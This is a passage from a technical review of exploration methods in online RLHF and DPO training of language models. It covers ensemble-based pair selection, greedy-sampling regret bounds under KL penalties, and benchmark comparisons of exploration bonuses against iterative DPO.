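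Another problem is that the mutual information in the objective includes the rewards themselves, while the learner sees only preference labels. Seeing the reward of the garbled text would immediately identify the right ensemble member, because the three members give it different scores. The garbled text would therefore count as just as informative as B, and only its low expected reward would rule it out. The proof limits the total information to log K as if the learner saw and kept these rewards, so the limit does not follow as printed.

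Qi and colleagues also propose a simpler version that turns the information term into a bonus on uncertain rewards, so that PPO can optimize it. They report no experiments with either version.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari et al., March 2026) applies an ensemble to a larger policy and a much broader set of prompts. The policy is a supervised fine-tuned version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. It is trained on 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and tested on another 1,000. The rater is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It samples its choice between responses with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model.

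For each batch of 64 prompts, the method works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The 100 ensemble members predict the outcome for each of the 120 possible pairs.
3. The rater labels the pair whose predicted probability has the highest variance.
4. The labels update the ensemble and a separate reward estimate.
5. The reward estimate guides the next update of the policy.

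The ensemble affects the policy update only through the pairs it chooses, and it adds less than 5 percent to the parameter count. Asghari and colleagues call this information-directed exploration, but their rule for choosing pairs has no term for expected reward, unlike Qi and colleagues' objective. It is the same infomax rule that performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. One possible reason it succeeded here is that the policy improves during training, so fewer labels are wasted on poor answers among the 16 candidates.

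With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The offline baseline collected all its comparisons from the starting model, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the policy against that reward model. Win rates measure how often the simulated rater prefers a policy's responses to the starting model's.

Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate methods:

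- **Periodic training** collects 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, retrains both models from their starting points, and collects the next 400 batches from the new policy.
- **Online training** updates both models after every batch, as the full method does, but picks two of the 16 responses at random for the rater.

Both did much better than offline training, but neither matched the full method. The tenfold saving therefore combines the benefits of online training and of exploration. Asghari and colleagues describe each benefit as enormous, but give a figure only for the combined gain.

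The gap between online training and the full method is fairly good evidence that exploration helps. Both use fresh responses and nearly the same updates, and they differ mainly in which pair the rater sees. The full method also has a more complex reward estimate, but this change did not help the other methods.

The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret. Besides using fresh responses, online training updates the policy on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, while offline training uses random pairs. It also makes additional policy updates on new prompts, using reward estimates instead of labels. Some of its advantage may therefore come from getting more training out of each label.

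### How the 1,000-fold projection works

Asghari and colleagues project that with a million labels, their method would match offline training on a billion, a gain of 1,000-fold. To obtain this figure, they fitted the win rates of each method with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants chosen separately for each method. The formula assumes that both win rates approach 100 percent as labels accumulate. A larger b means that the remaining shortfall shrinks faster.

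Setting the two formulas equal gives the number of offline labels needed to match a given number of labels under the new method. For the gain to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the new method's b must be about 2.2 times that of offline training. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. If the ratio were 1.9 and the gain at 20,000 labels stayed the same, the gain at a million would be about 340-fold.

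The offline curve also has to be extrapolated from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times as many, and it could easily level off over that range. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that all the methods in their experiment leveled off, which they attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models.

The Weekly Salt's newsletter review *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also points out that the whole study depends on one simulated rater. That rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and its standards are fixed. Human annotators may depart from the model and change their standards, so the saving could be smaller with them.

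### Why online training collapsed, and how a small nudge prevented it

Earlier online methods also had a problem that Asghari and colleagues call "tanking," in which performance improved for a while and then dropped sharply. Developers could revert to a policy from before the drop or delay the drop with a lower learning rate, but both remedies led to worse results than the new method.

The explanation starts with the policy update. For a response y compared with y′, the update changes the log-probability of y with strength

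p(y beats y′) − ½,

where p is the reward model's prediction. Training uses each pair in both orders. If y is predicted to win 70 percent of the time, y gets an upward push of 0.2 and y′ a downward push of 0.2. A separate penalty holds the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights. This limits how fast the policy can change, but unlike a penalty tied to a fixed reference model, it does not limit how far it can eventually go.

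The solution is to add a small positive number ε, the "affirmative nudge," to every push. With ε = 0.05, for example, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15. If the responses are nearly equal, with a predicted win rate of 52 percent, the pushes are +0.07 and +0.03, so training reinforces both.

Asghari and colleagues show that this prevents the collapse but do not explain why. A plausible reason is that repeated downward pushes could move probability to responses that the policy has never sampled and the reward model has never scored. The nudge weakens the downward pushes and strengthens the upward ones, which helps keep probability on responses that have been sampled and scored.

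The nudge changes only how the policy learns, not which pairs the rater sees. Since the nudge was enough to prevent the collapse, a shortage of informative comparisons was probably not the main cause. The nudge also works in roughly the opposite direction to the bonuses in SELM and XPO, which lower the probability of familiar responses. In this experiment, the policy needed a push towards its own samples to stay stable, and exploration came from the choice of pairs.

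### The ensemble can choose only from what the policy writes

All 16 candidates come from the current policy, which limits how much the ensemble can help with rare responses. Even if the ensemble always chose a rare answer when one was available, the rater would see such answers at most eight times as often as with two random responses, because there are eight times as many samples. An answer with a probability of one in a million would still appear in only about one of every 62,500 sets of candidates.

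The sampling method narrows the choice further. The policy samples each token of a candidate from the five most likely options. This avoids many incoherent answers but rules out any response that contains a less likely token. If "Hold" is not among the five most likely first tokens for the Moon prompt, the policy cannot produce an answer beginning "Hold a ball in front of a lamp", however many candidates it generates.

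Within these limits, the ensemble can find differences between answers even before it has seen any labels. Asghari and colleagues illustrate this with a question on why the US government restricted private gold holdings in 1933. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was two nearly identical sentences. In the pair with the highest variance, both answers gave the same reason, but one supported it with background on the Depression and the other with quotations from the article. Because the ensemble was untrained, its disagreements could reflect only differences in how the language model represented the texts, much like the uncertainty radius that DEPO computes from hidden states. The ensemble then learns from labels which of those differences affect the rater's choice.

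Labels on other prompts can also make the lamp-and-ball answer common enough to appear among the candidates. Asghari and colleagues suggest choosing informative prompts as well as informative responses, which could speed this up. But their method has no way to seek out a good response that the policy almost never writes.

### What the results mean for bonuses in the DPO loss

Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy online without a separate reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with online training that used a reward model. This casts some doubt on the approach of SELM, VPO and XPO, which rely on the policy's implicit reward and were designed partly to avoid needing a separate model.

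A separate reward model has two advantages. It can score any number of new responses, so what it learns from one label can guide many policy updates. Plain DPO learns only from the labelled pairs. A separate reward model may also capture preferences more accurately, as Zhang, Zhou and Cai found when they compared offline and iterative DPO. Neither advantage depends on exploration, so adding an exploration bonus to the loss would not replace them.

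The bonuses may still help, however. Asghari and colleagues give few details of the versions without a reward model and do not report adding an optimistic bonus to any of them. SEA's results also suggest that the DPO loss is not the obstacle, since SEA trains its policy with that loss and gets its uncertainty estimates and extra labels from the ensemble. A developer could add XPO's bonus to such a system to make rare responses more common, and use the ensemble to choose which ones to compare. A fair test would compare methods with and without the bonus, using the same reward model and number of policy updates.

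## When is ordinary sampling from the current policy enough?

Bonuses, special samplers and ensembles make online training more complicated, and several theorems published since 2025 suggest that a learner can sometimes do without them. These theorems concern greedy sampling, in which the learner fits a reward function to the labels so far, works out the best policy for that function under the usual KL penalty, and samples from that policy. The method is called greedy because it ignores uncertainty in the reward estimates, though the policy still picks its responses at random.

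*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that the regret of greedy sampling grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. But the bound contains a factor exponential in 1/β, so it is consistent with Xie and colleagues' proof that passive sampling can be exponentially slow.

### Logarithmic regret without optimism

In each round, the greedy algorithm does the following:

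1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
2. Have the rater choose between them.
3. Find the reward function r̂ that best fits all the labels so far.
4. Make the new policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β).

Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward function is one of N candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total shortfall on the penalized objective over T rounds is then at most

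(4/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·d·log(NT/δ).

The quantity d is the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one. If rewards are linear in k features, d is about k times a logarithm. The theorem in the main text shortens the factor multiplying d to e^(1/β), and the full factor comes from the proof.

In ordinary bandit problems, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. With a million comparisons, √T is 1,000, while log T is about 14. Heyang Zhao and colleagues obtained logarithmic regret under a KL penalty earlier in 2025, but they used optimism and assumed that the learner sees numerical rewards. The greedy proof relies on a lemma from their earlier work that bounds the shortfall of a greedy policy by 1/β times the average squared error in its reward estimates.

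The shortfall grows roughly with the square of the reward error because the greedy policy is the exact optimum for slightly wrong rewards, and an objective is nearly flat around its optimum. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, β is 1, and the true reward gap is 1. If the learner estimates the gap as 1.1, its policy falls short by 0.00095. If it estimates 1.2, the shortfall is 0.0037, about four times as large. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t after t comparisons, so the total shortfall grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about log T. Without the penalty, the shortfall is generally proportional to the error itself, and the total grows as √T.

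The paper also gives the first logarithmic bound for preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, including cyclic ones. For these preferences, the target is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. The bound has a factor that grows as e^(9/β), which *When Greedy Sampling Explores* later reduced to e^(1/β).

### Why a penalized policy keeps exploring

Greedy learners usually fail because they abandon an option after a few unlucky results and never try it again. A KL penalty prevents this by limiting how much the best policy can change each reference probability. The policy multiplies that probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. This multiplier always lies between e^(−R_max/β) and e^(R_max/β), whatever rewards the learner has estimated.

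The lower limit matters most for exploration. In the Moon example, suppose the reference model gives the lamp-and-ball answer (B) 1 percent of the time, and the learner wrongly scores B lower than the paragraph about sunlight (A) by 1, the full reward range. The table shows how rare B can become under the greedy policy, along with the factor in front of d in the regret bound.

| β | Largest possible multiplier | Lowest probability of B | Factor in the regret bound |
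|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 270 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1 in 730 | 1,187 |
| 0.33 | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 13,160 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 1 in 2.2 million | 53 billion |

At β = 1, ordinary sampling will keep producing B and the labels will correct the mistake, but at β = 0.1 the policy almost never produces B. If rewards instead run from −B_max to B_max, the range doubles and the largest multiplier is e^(2B_max/β), or about 485 million with B_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

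At that setting, the regret bound gives no useful limit until the learner has made tens of billions of comparisons, because the bound has a factor of 53 billion and the shortfall in a single round cannot exceed 2.

The simulation in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* used much stronger penalties. It had six possible responses and rewards that depended on five-dimensional descriptions of the prompt and the response. At β = 1, greedy sampling learned at about the same rate as two optimistic versions, though its total regret was slightly higher as training went on. Runs at β = 0.5 and 0.33 also converged. Because there were only six possible responses, the simulation did not test whether greedy sampling can find a rare one.

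### Where optimism overtakes greedy sampling

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes the eluder dimension from the bound, replacing d with log T. Because the multipliers are limited, any two candidate policies assign a response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β), so every past comparison provides some information about every later policy. After t comparisons, the squared error under any candidate policy is at most of order e^(2/β)/t, up to logarithmic factors, however complicated the reward functions are.

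For an optimistic learner, the same paper proves a regret bound proportional to d/β or √(dT), whichever is smaller, again up to logarithmic factors. This bound has no exponential in 1/β, so the greedy bound is smaller only if e^(2/β)·log T is less than d. With 60,000 comparisons and constants left out, d would have to be more than about 81 at β = 1 and more than 5 billion at β = 0.1.

A small simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions followed the same pattern, although the learner saw numerical rewards instead of preferences. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic method when β was large or moderate. As β fell towards 0.0005, the greedy learner increasingly got stuck on worse responses, and the optimistic method did better.

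When β is large, an optimistic learner gains little from sampling bad responses, because the reference model's randomness already provides enough variety. The comparison also favours optimism more than a comparison of practical methods would, because it assumes an exact optimistic policy, which is impractical for a language model.

### If only the top-ranked response matters

All these bounds concern the whole policy, including how often it gives its second- and third-best answers. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies how quickly the learner identifies the best answer. For each prompt, temperature-zero regret is the gap in true reward between the best available response and the one that the fitted reward function ranks highest. The name refers to sampling at a temperature of zero, which always gives the top option.

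Kang's algorithm draws both responses from the current policy, as plain online DPO does, and the result also applies to DPO if each update finds the exact minimum over all the data. The main condition is a margin. On every prompt, and under every candidate reward function, the best response must beat all others by at least Δ. Total temperature-zero regret then stays below a fixed number however long training continues. The proof has four steps:

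1. If every estimated reward is within Δ/2 of the true one, the top-ranked response is correct, so small errors do no harm.
2. A reward function that ranks the wrong response first on a meaningful share of prompts must predict labels worse than the true one. On pairs from the reference model, its average loss is higher by at least some amount γ.
3. The current policy gives each response at least e^(−2B_max/β) times as often as the reference model does. Each pair therefore appears at least e^(−4B_max/β) times as often, and the difference in loss on the actual data is at least γ·e^(−4B_max/β).
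4. The probability that a wrong reward function still fits best after t comparisons falls exponentially with t. Adding up these probabilities over all rounds gives a finite total.

The total is finite but can be enormous, since it grows with e^(8B_max/β)/γ², the inverse square of the difference in step 3. With B_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential alone is about 5 × 10³⁴.

The amount γ also depends on the reference model's coverage, though the symbol doesn't show it. Suppose B beats A 73 percent of the time and a wrong reward function predicts 27 percent. The wrong function's loss is then higher by 0.46 on pairs that contain both answers and no higher on the rest. If the reference model produces B 1 percent of the time, the average increase in loss is about 0.009 per pair. If it produces B one time in a million, the average increase is about 0.0000009, and 1/γ² is roughly 100 million times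 larger.

Kang proves a stronger result for offline training on pairs from the reference model. Expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the bound does not include the penalty from step 3. By this measure, fresh samples from the current policy have no proven advantage over samples from the reference model. The theorem therefore explains why simple methods can identify the best response quickly, but it does not explain why online training often does better than offline training.

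Kang's simulation reused the six-response problem. At β = 1, 0.5 and 0.33, the top-ranked response was almost always correct well before the hundredth comparison. Coverage was excellent because the reference model produced each response with probability 1/6. Kang also searched for a problem with a clear margin and used the 47th candidate, where the best response led by at least 0.27 on every prompt and by 1.9 on average.

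### What temperature-zero regret leaves out

A learner can have zero regret by this measure while its policy rarely gives the best answer. In the Moon example with β = 1, the regret on this prompt is zero as soon as the learner ranks B above A. But if B starts at 1 percent and its reward is 1 higher than A's, even the best penalized policy would give A 97 percent of the time.

A developer could close this gap by generating many responses and showing the one the reward function ranks highest. This works only if B is among them, since nobody can search all possible texts for the highest estimated reward.

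Temperature-zero regret also ignores the KL penalty, which protects against errors in the reward function. The top-ranked text of all possible texts may be a strange response whose reward the reward model greatly overestimates. Kang's assumption that the true reward function is among the candidates rules this out in the long run, but a real reward model is only an approximation.

The margin is also hard to achieve with text. Adding a harmless word to the best explanation of the Moon's phases should barely change its reward, so the margin between individual texts must be tiny. Kang interprets the condition as a meaningful separation between candidate responses. Such a separation is more plausible between kinds of explanation than between wordings, but the theorem would need to be restated to treat paraphrases as one response.

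### How the upper and lower bounds fit together

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* leaves open whether its exponential factor is necessary. The two-response example of Xie and colleagues shows that some exponential factor is necessary. Its two candidate reward functions are the true one and one that rates *a* and *b* equally. The learner almost always compares *b* with *b*, so it may keep the second function. Taking one response from the reference model does not help, because the current policy is the reference model.

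The example is stronger if the better response is rarer. Let *a* have reward 1 and *b* reward 0, and let the reference model give *a* with probability e^(−7/(8β)). The best policy still scores at least 1/8 more than the reference model on the penalized objective, but the learner has a 37 percent chance of seeing no *a* in the first ½·e^(7/(8β)) rounds. That is about 3,200 rounds at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10³⁷ at β = 0.01. The greedy upper bound grows faster, as e^(2/β), so at β = 0.1 the worst case could be anywhere from a few thousand comparisons to tens of billions.

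The difficulty remains even when each candidate reward function rates one response clearly higher, as Kang's theorem requires. The original example, with rewards of 1 and ½, meets this requirement if the function that rates the responses equally is replaced with one that rates *b* higher by ½. If the learner adopts the wrong function, its policy produces *a* even less often than the reference model does. With both responses drawn from the current policy, the first *a* takes about ½·e^(5/(8β)) rounds to appear, or 7 × 10²⁶ at β = 0.01. If one response came from the reference model, *a* would appear about once in 268,000 pairs. Kang proves that total regret is bounded in both cases, but in the first case the learner would never reach the bound in practice.

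The upper and lower bounds both depend on β through coverage. Xie and colleagues noted that a KL penalty limits how far any policy can depart from the reference model, but they considered this guarantee trivial because the limit is so large at small β. They also expected tighter bounds to be possible at large β, and the greedy results confirm this.

With good coverage, the exponential factor e^(2/β) in the greedy bound is much larger than necessary. A probability can't exceed 1, so a response that the reference model gives 1 percent of the time can become at most 100 times as common, even if β is tiny. Let C be the largest ratio of any candidate policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. When one response in each pair comes from the reference model, 2(C + 1) can replace e^(2/β). The derivation uses the fact that the error in the gap between two responses is at most the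 sum of the errors in their gaps to a third. If the reference model gives every response at least 1 percent of the time, C is at most 100 and the new factor is at most 202, compared with 485 million for e^(2/β) at β = 0.1.

Any single long text has a probability far below 1 percent, so for language models it is more useful to consider how often the reference model produces a good *kind* of response, and whether the reward model treats different examples of that kind as similar.

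Developers who treat the penalty only as a safeguard may want a guarantee about reward alone. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts the greedy bound into one without the penalty, for a class of preference models that allows cycles. It assumes that no policy's KL divergence from the reference model exceeds some limit D. The penalty can then account for a shortfall of up to about β·D per round, so the guarantee is useful only if β is small. But the greedy bound is informative only if T is larger than about e^(2/β), so β can't be much smaller than 2/log T. That is 0.14 with a million comparisons and 0.10 with a billion, so a thousand times as many labels would reduce the β·D term by only a third. XPO's bound lets β shrink much faster as T grows.

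### Resetting the reference model

The theorems assume that β and the reference model stay fixed throughout training, but some methods, including SELM and the tested version of SE-POPO, make the latest policy the new reference model after each round. The limits on how far a policy can move then apply to each round separately. If the reward estimates stay the same, k such rounds lead to the same policy as one round with β/k.

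Resetting the reference model can gradually make a rare answer common. Suppose the first reference model gives B 1 percent of the time, β is 0.5, and the learner correctly estimates that B is better by 1. With a fixed reference model, the policy gives B 6.9 percent of the time however many rounds it trains. With resets, the share rises to 6.9 percent after one round, 36 percent after two and 80 percent after three. Because each round multiplies the odds of B by only 7.4, the learner can use the labels to correct a mistake before the policy has moved far.

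However, resetting removes the lower limit that keeps the policy trying answers the learner has rated badly. If the learner wrongly estimates that B is worse by 1, B's share falls to 0.14 percent after the first round and would stay there with a fixed reference model. With resets, it keeps falling, to 0.018 percent and then 0.0025 percent. Drawing the second response from the reference model no longer protects against this, because the new reference model is an earlier policy that seldom gives B. The greedy theorems could apply within each round, but they don't guarantee that a later reference model will cover good responses as well as the first one did.

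### Conditions for ordinary sampling

The table assumes a reward range of 1. The "best kind" of response is a group of responses that the reward model treats as similar, such as hands-on explanations.

| Condition | Ordinary sampling is probably enough | Deliberate exploration may be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of β | β is near 1, so no response can become more than 2.7 times rarer than under the reference model | β is 0.1 or less, so a mistaken policy can make a response 22,000 times rarer |
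| Coverage by the reference model | It gives the best kind of response about 1 percent of the time, which puts one in about 2 percent of early pairs | It gives the best kind once in a million tries, which puts one in about 1 of every 500,000 early pairs |
| Margin of the best response | The gap is about 1, and some 20 comparisons with the next-best response establish the ranking | The gap is about 0.1, and establishing the ranking takes some 1,600 comparisons, though a mistake costs little; even a large gap is no help if the best response never comes up |
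| Number of labels | With 60,000 labels and a best kind that appears once in 3,000 tries, about 40 pairs include it | With 60,000 labels and a best kind that appears once in a million tries, there is only about a 1 in 8 chance that any pair includes it |

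## How large are the measured gains?

Papers that introduce an exploration bonus usually report chat-benchmark scores 2 to 5 points higher than iterative DPO's. But when Li and colleagues ran SELM, XPO and VPO under the same conditions on two models, the average advantage over DPO was about zero. Gains have been larger on mathematics and programming problems, though the evidence comes from one experiment in each subject.

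### Results in the original papers

The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers and adjusts for their length. All four experiments ran for three rounds and started from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

| Method | Training prompts | Rater | Iterative DPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Three sets of 20,000 | Model that compares two responses directly | 27.33 | 29.35 |
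| GEB, three versions | UltraFeedback | Reward model (URM) | 25.72 | 24.90, 26.10 and 28.27 |
| SE-POPO | UltraFeedback | Reward model (GRM) | 36.10 | 40.12 |
| DEPO | UltraFeedback | Reward model (GRM) | 36.14 | 41.56 |

XPO also scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9 for DPO. Xie and colleagues caution that two runs of the same method can differ by 3 to 4 points on either benchmark, so chance alone could explain gains of 2.0 and 2.3.

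The DPO column varies by more than 10 points, more than any bonus adds. Scores are comparable only within a paper, because the raters, prompts and benchmark procedures differ between papers. Xie and colleagues measured a score of 32.58 for Meta's released Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Chen and colleagues list the same model at 22.92.

SELM's best-known gains are measured against the starting models. Zhang and colleagues report that, with PairRM as the rater, SELM raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 16.24 points for Zephyr-7B-SFT and 11.75 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These gains include whatever three rounds of preference training would have achieved without a bonus. SELM also outperformed iterative DPO in direct comparisons. Cen, Mei and colleagues report better performance with VPO on summarization and standard benchmarks, and COPO outperformed online DPO on Llama 3.

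Chen and colleagues place little weight on AlpacaEval 2 because its judge is not the rater that supplied the training labels. They prefer to use the same reward model for labeling and judging, since a real product would have to please the same people throughout. SE-POPO's advantage over DPO is 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only about 1 point when the training reward model is the judge. Under that reward model, SE-POPO's win rate against the starting model was 73.3 percent on held-out training prompts, compared with 72.4 percent for DPO. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the win rates were 92.4 percent for SE-POPO and 91.3 percent for DPO.

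### Comparisons under shared conditions

Li and colleagues trained two models with each method, using the same prompts and the same reward model to rate responses. The table shows win rates against the starting model under the usual KL penalty.

| Starting model | DPO | SELM | XPO | VPO | GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.11% | 74.19% | 72.40% | 71.61% | 74.34% to 74.98% |
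| Mistral 7B | 78.42% | 77.56% | 79.71% | 78.57% | 79.71% to 81.00% |

SELM, XPO and VPO each scored higher than DPO on one model and lower on the other. The six differences from DPO average −0.1 points. SELM and XPO had higher average rewards than DPO on both models, but the gains were less than 0.01, smaller than the 0.02 to 0.03 variation in average reward between repeated DPO runs on these models.

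Li and colleagues then repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times. The win rates had standard deviations of about 0.9 to 1.3 points, and GEB's average advantage was 1.0 to 1.7 points on Llama and 2.1 to 3.1 on Mistral. They also tested two other penalties, for 18 comparisons with DPO in all. GEB was ahead in all 18, and 13 of the differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The comparisons share only six sets of DPO runs, so they are not independent, but they are still the best evidence that a bonus in the loss can produce a small gain on chat prompts.

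The repeated runs matter because the main GEB results come from the best of five bonus weights. If the bonus had no effect and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five would still beat the average by about 1.2 points, which is close to the smallest gains in the table.

SELM, XPO and VPO were each run only once. If their results vary as much as GEB's, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so given the results in the table, these bonuses could have no effect or a real gain of about a point. Reliably detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would take about seven runs of each method.

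GEB's ranking also depends on the judge. Of its three versions, the one with the highest win rate on Llama, 74.98 percent, scored 24.90 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below DPO. The version with the lowest win rate had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score of the three.

The other shared comparison is in the DEPO paper, where Zhang and colleagues report results for four methods:

| | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
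|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 41.56 ± 0.60 |
| Win rate, held-out training prompts | 72.5% ± 0.66 | 72.9% ± 0.57 | 73.2% ± 0.54 | 74.1% ± 0.53 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.2% ± 0.47 | 91.6% ± 0.35 | 92.4% ± 0.67 | 92.8% ± 0.39 |

POPO here means the simplified algorithm that Chen and colleagues tested under the name SE-POPO. On AlpacaEval 2, DEPO beats DPO by much more than the reported spread. It beats POPO by 1.4 points, which is only about one and a half times the combined spread, and the two are practically tied on AlpacaEval's prompts when the rater used in training judges the responses.

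These figures are probably not an independent replication of the SE-POPO experiment. Chen and colleagues reported AlpacaEval scores of 36.10, 38.23 and 40.12 for the first three methods. The new scores differ by at most 0.04, although the stated spread is about 0.6, and independent training runs would very rarely agree so closely for all three methods. The average rewards after the first and second rounds are also identical in the two papers for all three. In DEPO's comparison of samplers, the two rewards for the mixed sampler, −4.09 and −2.63, also appear in Chen and colleagues' table, which describes plain iterative DPO. The DEPO paper therefore adds evidence about DEPO but little about the older methods.

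### How many labels do the bonuses save?

Developers propose these bonuses mainly to save labels, but the experiments usually compare final scores after a fixed number of rounds. The scores after each round allow a rough estimate of the saving. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, DPO scored 27.33 on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, while XPO scored 24.65 after two rounds and 29.35 after three. If XPO's score rose steadily during the third round, it passed 27.33 after about 2.57 rounds, a saving of about 14 percent.

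The same calculation gives the following savings for the other tests:

| Method | Measure | DPO, round 3 | Method, round 2 | Method, round 3 | Estimated saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, original paper | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.33 | 24.65 | 29.35 | 14% |
| XPO, original paper | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 19% |
| XPO, in the SE-POPO paper | Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.37% | 67.31% | 73.01% | 4% |
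| SE-POPO | Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.37% | 68.24% | 73.33% | 6% |
| SE-POPO | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.30% | 89.06% | 92.42% | 11% |
| DEPO | Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.5% | 68.9% | 74.1% | 10% |
| DEPO | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.2% | 89.5% | 92.8% | 16% |

The estimates are crude, and a one-point difference in any score would change them considerably. But no method matched DPO's third-round score after only two rounds, so none saved as much as a third of the labels. The ensemble methods achieved far larger savings, including the tenfold gain at Google DeepMind, although part of that came from training more effectively on each label.

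Three rounds also leave little time for exploration to work. In the first round, both responses in each pair come from the starting model, whether or not the loss contains a bonus, so a bonus can improve the comparisons only from the second round. The XPO results fit this pattern. XPO was behind DPO on both chat benchmarks after the first round, by 1.1 and 0.5 points, and moved ahead in the second.

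Better comparisons cannot explain SE-POPO's early lead over DPO. On AlpacaEval's prompts, SE-POPO was 1.9 points ahead after the first round, before the two methods had sampled from different policies, and its lead had shrunk to 1.1 points by the end. The bonus must have changed what the policy learned from the same kind of data. One change is that SE-POPO's answers became 9 percent longer than DPO's, and these win rates do not adjust for length. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that XPO and SE-POPO both produce slightly longer answers, and explain that lowering the probability of the sampler's responses gives the policy an incentive to write more.

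### Problems with rare correct answers

Theory predicts that exploration matters most when the starting model seldom produces the best answer. Chat prompts are a poor test of this because a fine-tuned model usually gives an acceptable answer within a few tries. Li and colleagues ran a better test, using mathematics problems that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, had failed to solve in two attempts. A program labeled the solutions by checking their answers, and each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution.

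They measured pass@16, the share of test problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct:

| Test | DPO | GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8% | 92.8% to 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6% to 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2% to 29.5% |
| Average | 56.9% | 61.9% to 62.8% |

The average gain of 5 to 6 points is about three times as large as GEB's gain on chat prompts. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about two more problems solved, but the gain on OlympiadBench, a larger test, is similar.

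Pass@16 particularly rewards variety. Suppose one policy always solves half the problems and never the rest, while a second solves each problem half the time. A single answer from either is correct 50 percent of the time, but the first policy scores 50 percent on pass@16 and the second nearly 100 percent. A higher score therefore indicates that GEB's policies can reach correct solutions to more problems, which is useful if more training will follow. It does not indicate how often a user would get a correct answer on the first try. Li and colleagues did not include SELM, XPO or VPO in this test.

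In DEPO's programming experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and preferred whichever of two programs passed more test cases. The table gives the share of problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, that each model solved on its first try.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
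| POPO | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO scored higher than DPO by 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones. The gain on medium problems is large relative to DPO's score of 14.5. But if DEPO's gains came from finding rare correct programs, they should be greatest on hard problems, and they were greatest on easy ones, where the starting model already solved more than half. XPO and POPO gained less than a point at every level. The starting model also did better on hard problems than on medium ones, which suggests that the categories are small or that the labels don't match how difficult the problems are for this model.

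The theory's other main prediction is that passive sampling gets stuck when β is small, so the gap between DPO and an exploring method should widen as β falls. Zhang and colleagues trained DEPO with β at 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and its final win rates on AlpacaEval's prompts were 92.3, 92.8 and 92.1 percent, a difference of less than a point over a tenfold change in β. They give no matching results for DPO at these values, so the experiment can't show whether the gap widened.

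### Active selection against random pairs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether choosing pairs actively improves online DPO. The current policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and one of two rules decided which pairs the rater would label. Random selection drew pairs from the candidates by chance. Active preference learning (APL) worked in two stages:

1. Rank the prompts by the policy's entropy, which it estimates from the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers, and keep the prompts with the most.
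2. From those prompts, choose the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

Both rules had the same number of labels and training steps. Oh and colleagues used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of 10,000 examples (on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions). The six raters were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver), and three sizes of GPT-5. They ran each combination with three random seeds. They measured the win rate against the starting model and the average change in accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

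Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. For each rater, the table shows the number of these combinations and the number in which average accuracy fell by more than 9 points.

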